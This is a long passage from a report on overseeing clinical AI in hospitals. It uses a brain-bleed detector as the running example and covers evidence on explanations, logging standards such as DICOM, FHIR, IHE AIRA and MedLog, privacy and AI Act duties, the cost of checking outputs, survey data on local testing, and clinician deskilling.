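The second row gives some support to the view that explanations help. Two thirds of the studies that measured decisions found an improvement, and the randomised trial by Spitzer and colleagues found that explanations improved decisions compared with plain advice. Jabbour and colleagues also found a larger gain with explanations when the model was sound. The failures may be due more to heat maps than to explanations in general, since 37 of the 51 studies used heat maps, feature weights or similar methods. The review found more promising results for explanations that use examples or medical concepts, and the only two positive results on resistance to wrong outputs came from designs made for that purpose.

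The third row gives the first reason to doubt that explanations help clinicians tell right from wrong outputs. Any benefit should be clearest when the output is wrong, but only six studies tested this properly, and four of them found no clear benefit. In one, clinicians went along with 86% of deliberately misclassified cases. Some of the positive results in the second row also come from comparing AI plus an explanation with no AI at all, so the advice itself may have produced the gain. When 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. With explanations added, it was 88.5%, which was not a significant further change. *AI Consilium* cites another study in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses offered, even though the explanations contained errors.

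The count of positive studies is weak evidence for either side. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. The count also gives a survey asking a few doctors whether they like a heat map the same weight as a large randomised trial. Explanations do not even reliably raise trust. Nicolson and colleagues found no increase, and *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarises a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that confusing or badly matched explanations can reduce trust.

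The sceptics have the better case on whether explanations help clinicians catch errors, especially when the explanations are heat maps. Explanations can improve decisions on average, but there is little evidence that they help clinicians reject wrong outputs without also rejecting more correct ones. Independent signals about individual cases look more promising, although the evidence for them comes mainly from one trial with an unusually high error rate.

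If the maker of the bleed detector showed that radiologists like and trust its heat map, that would therefore be weak evidence that they can oversee the software. A more useful test would include missed bleeds and false flags at a realistic rate, and compare the heat map with a plain flag. Such a test needs many scans because errors are rare at that rate. If one output in 50 were wrong, a radiologist would have to read 1,000 scans to encounter 20 errors.

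## Keeping logs in hospital systems

A hospital has to combine records from several systems to find out how many scans were waiting when a radiologist dismissed a flag. Different companies built these systems, often long before anyone had to oversee AI. Each system kept its own record of the scan of the 71-year-old woman whose bleed the detector missed.

### One scan through the hospital

The emergency doctor orders the scan in the radiology information system (RIS), which manages orders and reports and gives each order a number. The scanner writes this number into the image files, with the patient's details, the time and the scan settings. It also gives the study, each series and each image a unique identifier. It then sends the files to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the archive from which radiologists open images. The scanner and archive can exchange files because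 both use DICOM, the international standard for medical images.

A forwarding program passes the series to the bleed detector. If the detector runs in the provider's cloud, a gateway usually removes the woman's name first and replaces her identifiers with codes. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes forwarding software that also logs every file transfer and how long each analysis took.

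The detector's score then has to reach the reading list. *Bringing AI to the clinic* describes how a Dutch university hospital did this through its PACS supplier's interface, which accepted a sorting value and a short text explaining the score. Finally, the radiologist reads the scan and signs a report, and the RIS sends a copy to the patient record.

The table shows a typical arrangement, though hospitals differ.

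| System | What it records | Who controls the record | How the trail can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIS | Order, order number, reason for the scan | Hospital | Staff scan an emergency patient before anyone enters the order |
| Scanner | Time, settings, identifiers | Hospital | The clock is wrong |
| PACS | Arrival of the images, who opened them | Hospital or its hosting company | Someone deletes or replaces the series |
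| Gateway | What left the hospital, under which code | Hospital or an intermediary | The table linking codes to patients is lost |
| Bleed detector | Version, threshold, score, errors | Provider, if it runs in the cloud | The model changes without notice |
| Reading list | Order of the scans | Hospital | The software saves only the current order |
| Report and patient record | Diagnosis, signature | Hospital | The report does not mention the detector |

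With a cloud system, the provider and the hospital have to pool their records to explain a delay. According to *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*, many connections between the hospital's own systems are partial or fragile. Staff get around the gaps with PDFs and external portals, which lose descriptive data such as identifiers.

### Where the trail breaks

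The identifiers that connect the records are easily lost, and the gateway removes the most obvious ones on purpose. If it assigns the code "K-20417" to the woman's study and deletes the link to her a week later, the provider still has a complete log entry, but nobody can tell that it is hers. Identifiers can also be missing within a result. An AI output may list four findings, and the DICOM standard does not always require a separate identifier for each. Without these, a radiologist who disagrees with one finding may have to reject the whole output.

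Log times can be misread even when every clock is accurate, because the cloud may log in universal time and the hospital in local time. On the night in October when European clocks go back, 02:14 occurs twice in Germany, so that local time without its offset from universal time could refer to either of two moments an hour apart. The hospital can avoid this by synchronising every system with a time server and recording the offset.

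Cloud software can change without anyone at the hospital installing anything. Khan and Saeed point out that when a product is built on another company's general-purpose model, that company may retrain the model and change how the product behaves clinically. The product's version number might stay the same. They recommend a contract that specifies how the hospital learns of such changes and who retests the product. The hospital can also run the same few reference scans through the detector every week. If a scan that always scored 0.41 now scores 0.52, something has changed.

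Disagreements between the radiologist and the software are the hardest to recover because they often appear only in free text. A radiologist who dismisses a flag may write "calcification in the left basal ganglia, no haemorrhage" without mentioning the detector. Someone then has to compare the report with the flag. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* found through interviews that such manual comparison was fairly common.

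A report can also leave it unclear whether the radiologist agreed with the AI. In a proposal for a new standard, IHE, an organisation that works on connecting health IT systems, describes a case in which an AI finds no collapsed lung and the radiologist's report does not mention one. The radiologist may have checked and agreed, or may have missed a collapsed lung that the AI also missed.

### Standards that can join the pieces

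A DICOM structured report stores findings as labelled data. For a flagged scan, it could contain the finding "suspected bleed", the score, and a link to the exact image, so that a program could later count the flags or match them with diagnoses. A screenshot of the same finding is of little use for this, though it may look just as clear to the radiologist. According to *Interactive Multimedia Reporting Technical Considerations*, most screen captures in reports do not link back to the source image.

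Two companies can follow DICOM and still produce systems that do not work together, because the standard often allows several ways to do the same thing. RSNA's *Integrating Imaging Tools Helps Radiology AI Deliver Real Value* quotes an expert who considers such incompatible choices almost inevitable. IHE therefore writes profiles, which specify how products should use existing standards for a particular task.

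IHE's *AI Results* profile specifies how products store and display findings, measurements, locations and heat maps as DICOM objects, whether the AI runs in the hospital or in the cloud. Under a second profile, IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), the radiologist's software creates a separate record of whether the radiologist accepted, modified or rejected each result, or was unable to assess it. The record names the person responsible.

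If the radiologist rejects a flag on a calcium deposit, the archive hides the rejected result from ordinary users so that a ward doctor does not mistake it for a diagnosis. Authorised reviewers, such as investigators, can still see it. If the radiologist finds a bleed that the detector missed, they can record it as an "added" result, which gives the hospital a structured record of the most dangerous kind of error.

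AIRA has two weaknesses for the bleed detector. The detector's main purpose is to move scans up the reading list, but AIRA covers only results stored as DICOM objects, so it misses a sorting value that reaches the list through a supplier's own interface. The profile also describes a way of monitoring performance in which staff mark the incorrect results and the software counts all others as accepted. An output that nobody checked would then look the same as one the radiologist had confirmed. IHE leaves it to hospitals to ensure that the assessments are right.

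Other standards cover events around the scan. The IHE audit trail profile, ATNA, records when and where systems send or display a result. The Australian Digital Health Agency's *IHE Radiology Technical Framework Supplement* describes SOLE, an operational log of events such as "study completed" and "report completed". A hospital can use this log to calculate waiting times.

Outside the imaging department, many systems exchange data through FHIR, a standard that divides health information into small units called resources. An AuditEvent resource records an action, such as a program reading the woman's file at 02:14. A Provenance resource records the entities and processes involved in producing another resource (*AeroSpectra Sentinel*, 2026). For a score of 0.41, it could identify the image series and software version used. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes combining DICOM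 and FHIR so that readers can trace important statements in a report to images, AI outputs and human edits.

#### How widely hospitals use them

DICOM is nearly universal in radiology, but its use for AI results is uneven. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that not all PACS viewers support structured reports and marked image regions from AI, and that some systems still rely on proprietary overlays or screenshots. Radiology Today's *Imaging Informatics* describes AI suppliers that deliver results as screenshots or PDFs.

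The IHE profiles AI Results, AIRA and the operational log are at an earlier stage, "trial implementation", in which suppliers can build and test a profile before IHE finalises it. The operational log was already at this stage in IHE's *Standardized Operational Log of Events (SOLE)* (2023). In a tracking sheet, IHE counts 13 suppliers that tested AI Results between 2022 and 2025, but this figure does not show how many hospitals use it.

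A hospital also needs several profiles at once. *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (Kämmerer, 2026) lists seven for a complete AI-supported reporting process. IHE's *Imaging Diagnostic Report* states that the profile covering the final report is not yet ready for production use.

FHIR has the necessary resources, but a hospital's software may not support them. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside warning system that was meant to attach the model version, time and risk score to every entry. The record system it used could not accept these entries, so the software writes a text note instead, which is not updated when the alert ends. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines* shows how to link an AI score to an AuditEvent, but it relies on local rules and supplies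 no tested profile that other hospitals could adopt.

Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, conclude that medicine has no broadly adopted standard for recording each use of AI. They propose one called MedLog, whose records have nine fields: header, model, user, target, inputs, internal artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. The software opens a record when an analysis starts, so even a failed analysis is logged, and other systems can add to the record later. For the woman's scan, the record would begin at 02:14, with the score added a minute later and the radiologist's diagnosis after 04:47.

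The team used MedLog in four deployments in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States, which shows that it can work with existing hospital systems. However, they had to adapt it at each site, and they acknowledge that the field still has to agree on how systems should exchange the records.

### Why logs refer to scans instead of copying them

Suppose the hospital sends 100 head scans a day to the detector and keeps the logs for 180 days, which makes 18,000 scans. If a full series takes up 500 MB and an event record 2 KB, the series would need 9 TB of storage and the event records 36 MB.

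| What the log keeps for each scan | Size per scan | After 180 days | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event record with a reference to the images | 2 KB | 36 MB | 730 MB |
| Event record and a heat map | about 1 MB | 18 GB | 365 GB |
| Event record and a full copy of the images | 500 MB | 9 TB | about 183 TB |

The PACS already holds the images, so logging copies of them would create a second set that needs its own backups, access rules and deletion dates. It would also give an intruder another place to steal them from. These are better reasons to avoid keeping copies for six months than the price of storage, which is not convincing on its own. A copy takes up 250,000 times as much space as an event record, but the 9 TB needed fits on a single modern hard disk.

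A MedLog record can contain an identifier that leads to the input. In a Swiss deployment, an intensive care model calculated each patient's risk of organ failure every five minutes. Noori and colleagues collected 223,840 records from 212 patients, and each record contained pointers to the relevant cells in a database.

Those pointers helped the team find a dangerous fault. Among patients who would deteriorate within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory result was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned that doctors order fewer tests when they are not worried. A doctor could have taken the falling score as a sign of recovery. The team could not have seen from a log of scores alone that the data were out of date.

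A reference is only useful while the original exists in the same form. Suppose the detector analyses thin slices, but the hospital keeps only thicker ones after 30 days to save space. If the woman complains in the third month, the log still contains the score of 0.41, but nobody can run the same images again. A thin layer of blood may also be harder to see on the slices that remain. Similarly, the laboratory may correct a blood value in a database after the model has used it, and the reference then leads to a number the model never received.

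The hospital can detect such changes by adding a hash to the log. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different code. A hash takes up only about 32 bytes, but the hospital cannot use it to restore the original file.

To repeat an analysis later, the hospital has to protect some originals from deletion. It could keep the exact input for every disputed case and for a random 1% of the rest. After 180 days, the random sample would contain 180 scans and take up 90 GB. The hospital would still usually be unable to reproduce an error that nobody noticed until after the normal deletion date.

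### Health data in the log

Even a 2 KB record can identify a patient. The entry for the woman's scan contains no name, but in a small hospital she may have been the only patient to have a head scan between two and three that night. The hospital can link the code to her, so for the hospital the entry is health data, which the GDPR gives special protection. Li notes in *Patient rights and AI medical chatbots* that the GDPR governs the personal data while the AI Act governs the system, and a hospital has to comply with both.

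The AI Act and the GDPR are in tension, since investigators want detailed logs kept for years and the GDPR limits how much personal data a hospital collects and how long it keeps them. After the AI Act's six-month minimum, the hospital has a stronger reason to keep some data than others. A software version and a score may help to explain an injury years later, but a detailed technical trace of an uneventful analysis probably won't.

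Noori and colleagues suggest keeping short summaries for a long time and detailed data for a shorter time. A hospital could combine this with separate stores, as in the following example, but it would have to justify the retention periods itself.

| Store | Contents | Who has access | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | Coded study number, version, threshold, score, errors | Quality team | After ten years |
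| Patient key | Link between coded numbers and patients | Two people in the records office | With the event log |
| Technical traces | Heat maps, intermediate results | Engineers investigating a fault | After six months |
| Staff key | Link between staff codes and names | Investigators of a specific incident | After one year |

Replacing names with codes is called pseudonymisation. It limits the damage if someone copies the event log, but the data remain personal because the hospital can use the patient key to link the codes back to names. Deleting the key early would protect privacy better, but nobody could then match a later diagnosis to the log entry for a missed bleed. The hospital should therefore keep the key for as long as it expects to investigate individual cases.

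#### Access by the provider

A provider that runs the detector in its cloud normally processes the data on the hospital's behalf and may use them only as the hospital instructs. Training version 4 on the same scans serves the provider's own purpose and needs a separate legal basis. The provider has a stronger case for using the data to monitor safety, because EU law requires this monitoring. The GDPR also allows the use of health data to ensure the safety of medical devices if EU or national law provides for it with suitable safeguards.

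The provider often does not need individual records. The hospital could report that the detector missed 12 of 100 bleeds in a quarter without identifying any patient, although patients in very small groups might still be recognisable. If engineers need to see the missed bleeds, IHE expects the hospital to anonymise the images and assessments first. The hospital should match each scan with its final diagnosis before anonymising them, because the link may be impossible to restore afterwards.

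Hospitals can also keep their logs on site and use a shared program to analyse them there, so that only the results leave the hospital. This could reveal that a fault affects one make of scanner across ten hospitals. Access rules are still necessary, because detailed logs can help an attacker copy a model or work out whether a particular patient's data were used to train it.

#### Logs that monitor staff

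MedLog's designers want records to identify the clinicians who use a system, by professional number where possible. These records would also create a file on how each clinician works.

The Vietnamese deployment shows how easily a manager could misread such a file. The software predicted the course of tetanus, and its log classified each alert as "handled" or "ignored". Clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about the most severely ill patients. They may have been tired of alerts, but Noori and colleagues also suggest that these patients' deterioration was already obvious. Ranking doctors by how many alerts they ignored could therefore penalise them for treating the sickest patients.

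National employment law often limits this kind of monitoring. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say when an employer introduces technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A hospital could agree with staff representatives that the quality team sees codes instead of names, that nobody uses the log for appraisals, and that investigators may look up a name only after a specific incident. The radiologist's name would still be on the signed report, so a patient could still find out who read her scan.

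### A prostate scan that no radiologist reads

With the bleed detector, a radiologist still reads every scan. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) examines software that would diagnose some patients without a radiologist. In its case study, an AI analyses prostate MRI scans and clinical data for signs of significant cancer. If it rules this out with high confidence, its output becomes the final diagnosis. All other scans go to a radiologist. The paper cites earlier work in which AI triage reduced radiologists' workload by 12.5%.

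When the AI rules out a scan, no radiologist writes a report to compare with its output. The log is then much more important, because it may be the only record of how the patient got a negative result.

The team sorted the duties that apply after sale into ten groups and compared the AI Act with the MDR. The two laws overlap on monitoring plans and on investigating serious incidents, but only the MDR requires manufacturers to report significant increases in non-serious incidents. Such an increase could occur if software still classified scans correctly but its heat maps matched the tumours less and less well. A manufacturer could discover this only if someone recorded where the heat map and the tumour were.

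Shojaei and colleagues recommend a more detailed log than Article 12 expressly requires. It would contain the AI's decisions and confidence scores, model versions, scanner settings, times, user actions, overrides, misses, near misses and clinicians' notes. If new symptoms lead a doctor to send a radiologist a scan that the AI had ruled out, the hospital should record the original output, the doctor's decision and the reason for it.

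The software can log most of this automatically, but not the cancers it misses. Those become known only when a biopsy or later scan finds them, which may take years. A urology or pathology department would then have to send the result back and match it with the old log entry, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months would rarely learn which cancers the software had missed.

The authors also say that when several ruled-out patients turn out to have cancer, the hospital should report the cluster, preserve the scans, outputs and heat maps, and avoid local fixes during the investigation. A technician who lowers the threshold straight away may protect the next patient, but could make it harder to establish what happened to the earlier ones. The hospital could instead send all scans to radiologists for the time being, which protects patients without altering the evidence.

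To limit the extra work, the team suggests adding a few structured fields to the RIS or PACS to record the AI's output, whether someone overrode it, and a brief reason. This would solve much of the free-text problem. The study is a legal analysis of one constructed case and includes no clinical data, so it cannot show how long the fields would take to fill in or whether doctors would complete them honestly when busy.

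### Note-taking tools and deleted recordings

Some hospitals use AI tools that record a consultation and draft the doctor's note. The provider or hospital may delete the recording soon after the doctor approves the note, which removes the only independent evidence of what the patient said.

A tool that only drafts notes is usually not high-risk. Khan and Saeed think an assistant that writes notes and letters from information clinicians supply is unlikely to be a medical device, because it has no medical purpose of its own. Drafting notes is also not one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The GDPR still applies, and so do the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act. The Article 50 rules cover disclosing AI use and marking AI-generated content, and do not require event logs.

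Adding a function can change the tool's legal status. Khan and Saeed cite a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that software may be a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect unsuitable drugs, interactions or excessive doses. If the note-taking tool began to warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations, it would probably become a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment, and therefore a high-risk AI system. A hospital might not notice the change if the function arrived in a routine cloud update.

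Errors in an ordinary note can also harm patients. Suppose the woman told the emergency doctor that she takes a blood thinner, which makes bleeding after a fall more dangerous. The draft note omits this, the tired doctor approves the draft, the radiologist sees no special reason to hurry, and the recording is gone by the next morning.

If the hospital has kept both the draft and the approved note, it can check whether the doctor deleted the information. If the draft never contained it, nobody can tell whether the tool missed it or the woman never said it. A transcript would help only partly, because it comes from the same software. If the software mistranscribed her words as "I don't take blood thinners", the transcript and the draft would contain the same mistake.

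Privacy is a much stronger reason to delete the recordings than lack of space. A recording contains the patient's voice, remarks about relatives and perhaps something she would never want in her file. Once the doctor has checked the note, the recording may no longer be needed, in which case the GDPR requires the hospital to delete it. Lack of space is not a good reason, because the files are small. At a common quality of 64 kilobits per second, a 15-minute consultation takes up about 7 MB, so 100 consultations a day would need only 130 GB after 180 days.

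Even if the tool were high-risk, Article 12 would not clearly prevent the recording from being deleted, because it requires a log of events and a recording is an input rather than an event. The log could lawfully contain only the time, the software version and a reference to the deleted file, unless an authority decided that traceability for the tool's purpose required keeping the original.

A hospital could keep recordings for two weeks after the doctor signs the note, so that patients and staff have time to report mistakes, and keep them longer if the note is disputed. With patients' consent, it could also keep a small sample of recordings for longer and have people compare them with the notes, since omissions are otherwise hard to detect. It should also keep the draft note, the approved note and a record of the software version.

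Later readers need to know that an AI drafted the note. *AI Act Compliance Within the MyHealth@EU Framework* proposes extra fields for European health records, including the AI's contribution and a statement on human involvement. These fields would prompt a doctor in another hospital to ask the woman again about blood thinners, but they could not show how carefully the first doctor had checked the draft.

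## Staff, time and local checks in hospitals

A hospital that has connected its logs still needs someone to read them. It also needs radiologists with enough time to check the bleed detector's outputs and enough skill to work without it. Article 26 of the AI Act gives much of this work to the hospital but does not specify how many people or hours it should take.

### What Article 26 asks of a hospital

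*Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's help desk, first requires technical and organisational measures to ensure that staff use the system according to its instructions. If the instructions limit the detector to adults, the hospital could set its forwarding program to hold back children's scans.

Overseers need competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". An experienced radiologist may be competent to reject a flag but have no training in the detector's weaknesses, and a well-trained junior may lack the authority to switch it off at night. The article doesn't define support and leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources, so it implies no staffing ratio. But a hospital would still struggle to argue that a single radiologist covering two sites has the necessary support.

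The hospital must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. For the detector, this includes sending slices of the thickness specified in the instructions. Before using the system, the hospital must inform the affected staff and their representatives. If it uses an emergency triage program listed in Annex III, it must also inform patients.

A hospital must suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

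Article 26 gives no figure for when to suspend use, and a single hospital may take months to notice a decline. Suppose an update reduces the detector's sensitivity from 95% to 85%. The general hospital, where 2% of scans show a bleed, has about 20 bleeds in 1,000 scans, or roughly three weeks' work. On average, the detector would miss one of them before the update and three after it. But chance alone would produce three or more misses in about 8% of such periods at 95% sensitivity, and two or fewer in about 40% of periods at 85%. A quality manager who counts three misses in one period therefore has grounds to call the provider, but not yet proof that the detector's performance has changed.

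### The weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4 contains a separate duty on AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. The duty has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The original text required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy.

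Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, organisations need only take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy and do not have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. Lawmakers cited the compliance burden, particularly on smaller enterprises, as a reason. The Commission must publish practical examples, and it and the member states must support organisations' efforts.

A hospital that offers a sensible online course could probably satisfy the new wording of Article 4 even if a third of its staff failed the final quiz. The amendment did not change Article 26, so overseers of high-risk systems will still need the necessary competence once that article applies. The change matters more for people who see the output without overseeing the system, such as a ward doctor who takes a missing flag to mean a normal scan, because Article 26 does not require the hospital to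 train them as overseers and Article 4 now requires less of the hospital.

### What thorough checking costs

Suppose the radiology department also buys a program that drafts reports on chest X-rays. It produces 200 drafts a day, and each saves a radiologist 60 seconds of dictation. If the radiologist needs 45 seconds to check each draft properly against the image and the request form, the checks take 150 minutes a day.

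net time saved = number of outputs × (time saved on each − time spent checking each)

| Checking time per draft | Checking time per day | Net time saved per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 minutes | 200 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 33 minutes | 167 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 45 seconds | 150 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 200 minutes | 0 minutes |
| 75 seconds | 250 minutes | −50 minutes |

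Corrections further reduce the time saved. If 20 of the drafts need 90 seconds of editing each, the 50 minutes left after careful checking shrink to 20. The family physician Tim Burdick warns in HIT Consultant that heavily editing AI-written text can take longer than writing from scratch. A department that promised its managers a saving of 200 minutes a day has allowed no time for checking, and the easiest way to deliver that saving is to check less.

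The program may still be worth buying if it improves the reports. But a hospital should measure the time saved with the checks included, and decide where additional checks do the most good. A rough rule is:

priority = chance that the output is wrong × chance that a check reveals it × harm if nobody notices ÷ time the check takes

In the calibration example, the bleed detector left 850 of the 1,000 scans unflagged, and 13 of those 850 showed a bleed. The radiologist reads every scan anyway, and so has to decide only which ones to spend another 45 seconds on.

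| Score of the unflagged scan | Scans | Bleeds among them | Additional time | Time per bleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.49 | 50 | 5 | 37.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Below 0.20 | 800 | 8 | 600 minutes | 75 minutes |

The hospital should check the scans just below the threshold first, because they contain ten times as many bleeds for the same checking effort. But more than half of the missed bleeds have low scores, and a hospital that checked only the scans near the threshold would not find them. It could also check a random tenth of the low-scoring scans, which takes an hour. That sample would contain less than one bleed on average, so its purpose is to estimate, over several months, how many bleeds the detector misses. The hospital could check more scans after an update or a change of scanner, and give priority to patients on blood thinners.

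A hospital can add checks to those the instructions require, but Article 26 does not let it replace the required checks with weaker ones. If the instructions require a radiologist to check every output, for example, the hospital cannot have the radiologist check only a sample.

### Alert load

Each new tool brings its own false flags. At the general hospital, the bleed detector produces 49 per 1,000 scans, or two or three a day. Five imaging tools with similar figures would produce about 12 a day, and staff would spend about 25 minutes a day on them if each took two minutes to open, check and dismiss. A hospital that assesses each purchase separately may never add up the total.

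Hospitals already use many tools at once. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that American hospitals with AI reported an average of about nine of 16 listed uses in 2025. Some of these uses don't produce alerts, including the most common, drafting notes from recorded consultations. But 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images. Most of those hospitals got their imaging tools only from companies other than their record-system supplier, which makes it harder to manage all the alerts in one place.

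Some of the better measurements of the effects of false alerts come from colonoscopy, where software marks suspected polyps (growths in the bowel) on live video while the doctor examines the patient. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, the software lengthens the examination by only 9 to 34 seconds on average, but doctors remove about 11% to 39% more polyps of a kind that was not turning into cancer. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* describes an added nine seconds as clinically unimportant, and its concern is instead the unnecessary removals, the laboratory costs and the anxiety they cause patients.

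A hospital that times only how long doctors look at the marks would miss most of the extra work and delay. For the bleed detector, it should also count the calls to the ward, the repeat scans, and the minutes that other patients wait because a scan was wrongly flagged.

### How many hospitals test and monitor their AI

*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, advises hospitals to test AI tools on local data that the developer did not use, because a CE mark does not show how a product performs on a particular hospital's scanners and patients. One test before launch is not enough. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose score stayed around 0.70 for 19 weeks after launch but varied between 0.66 and 0.74 within that period, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

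The most complete figures on local testing come from an annual survey of American hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report the share of hospitals with predictive AI that carried out each check on all or most of their models:

| Check | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% |
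| Monitoring after introduction | Not asked | 58% |

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) counts a broader group of hospitals as AI users in the 2024 data. Of these, 53% monitored most or all models after introducing them, and about a third did none of the three checks consistently.

These figures probably overstate how much hospitals check their models. The person who knew most about IT filled in the questionnaire, only about half of the hospitals replied, and a "yes" could mean weekly tracking or a single test on old cases. The survey covered predictive models connected with the patient record, such as those that warn of a patient's deterioration, so it only indirectly shows how hospitals treat imaging software.

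The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) reports, from an analysis of the 2023 data, that better-resourced hospitals were more likely to test AI. In 2024, Chang and colleagues found more testing in larger and urban hospitals and in those that belonged to a group. Small and independent hospitals were also less likely to use predictive AI. Among independent hospitals, 37% used it, compared with 86% of those in a group. If small and independent hospitals now buy AI without hiring anyone to test it, the average rate of testing could fall.

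Hospitals with experience of AI are not necessarily cautious about it. In Everson and colleagues' study, 40% of the hospitals that carried out all three checks consistently already used generative AI, compared with 61% of those that carried out only one.

Less information is available on staff and budgets. Three quarters of the hospitals in Chang and colleagues' survey said that more than one body was accountable for evaluating AI, most often a special committee. This may mean that several groups check each model, or that each group assumes another has done so. Pennic (2025), in *AI Risk Alert*, reports a market-research survey of 182 hospital leaders who planned to spend a median of 4.2% of their combined IT and quality budgets on AI governance and safety in 2026.

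UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports significant gaps in validation and testing, based on a survey of just over two dozen American health system leaders. More than 90% had introduced AI from outside companies, but only 44% had a dedicated platform for testing it first, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Most health systems lack dedicated AI testing platforms*. These percentages are rough because there were so few respondents. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that some worked with full copies of their live systems, while others weren't sure whether they had a test environment.

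There is less evidence from Europe, and it is no more encouraging. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, cite an EU study in which 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their duties under the Act. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* reports that, in a European radiology survey, only 29% of respondents who used AI devices considered themselves familiar with the MDR and its rules on monitoring after sale. The 16 radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* described a lack of resources on both sides of the Atlantic.

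*A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* studied eight English radiotherapy departments, six of which supplied data on software that outlines organs before treatment. Only two departments reported auditing their AI-assisted work. One had used three different tools in three consecutive years. Each change of tool makes the previous local test largely obsolete.

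Testing is also difficult for a small hospital. Dennstädt and colleagues describe an oncology centre running 100 past cases through a new system. If the general hospital tried this with 100 consecutive head scans, only about two would show a bleed. It would have to select 100 scans with confirmed bleeds, which it would need more than three months to accumulate, plus a set of scans without bleeds. If the detector then found 95 of the 100 bleeds, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would still run from about 89% to 98%. A result for the 15 patients with previous brain surgery would be nearly meaningless.

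### Do clinicians keep the skill to oversee AI?

A radiologist who has used the detector for five years may have become worse at finding bleeds without it. That would weaken oversight when the software is wrong, and it would matter even more if the hospital suspended the software.

Much of the current debate began with a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose results *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI, comparing examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

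The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The review mentions the mix of patients, the season and longer-term trends. The mix could differ, for example, if doctors chose to use AI for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer of these patients for the examinations without it. The researchers adjusted for several factors and the association remained, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also urges caution.

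A later prospective trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The seven inexperienced doctors' polyp detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. After the AI period it was 36.3%, not significantly different from the starting rate. The six experienced doctors did not improve with AI or get measurably worse after it.

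The results do not necessarily conflict. Doctors who gain nothing from a tool may not rely on it, and so would lose little when it is removed. With only 13 doctors, the trial could also have missed a modest decline. Both studies concern one procedure over a fairly short time, and neither can show what happens to a radiologist who has never worked without AI. HIT Consultant reports that 88% of respondents to an American Medical Association survey were concerned about losing skills, though the survey did not measure whether their skills had declined.

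The hospital can check for itself how well its radiologists read scans without the detector. Each radiologist could read 20 old scans a quarter with the flags hidden, including a few with thin bleeds, and the department could track the combined results over time. At three minutes a scan, this would take each radiologist an hour a quarter. It would also give them practice for times when the detector is off.

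### What the compliance guidance recommends

The guidance by Dennstädt and colleagues sets out a ten-step programme for healthcare facilities. The hospital sets up a committee with clinical, technical and legal members, lists all its AI systems, assesses the risks of each new one, tests it locally, trains staff, and monitors it in use. In their example, an oncology centre sends its board a quarterly dashboard showing the system's performance, override rates and near misses. A named clinician can switch off the recommendations immediately while leaving the patient data on screen.

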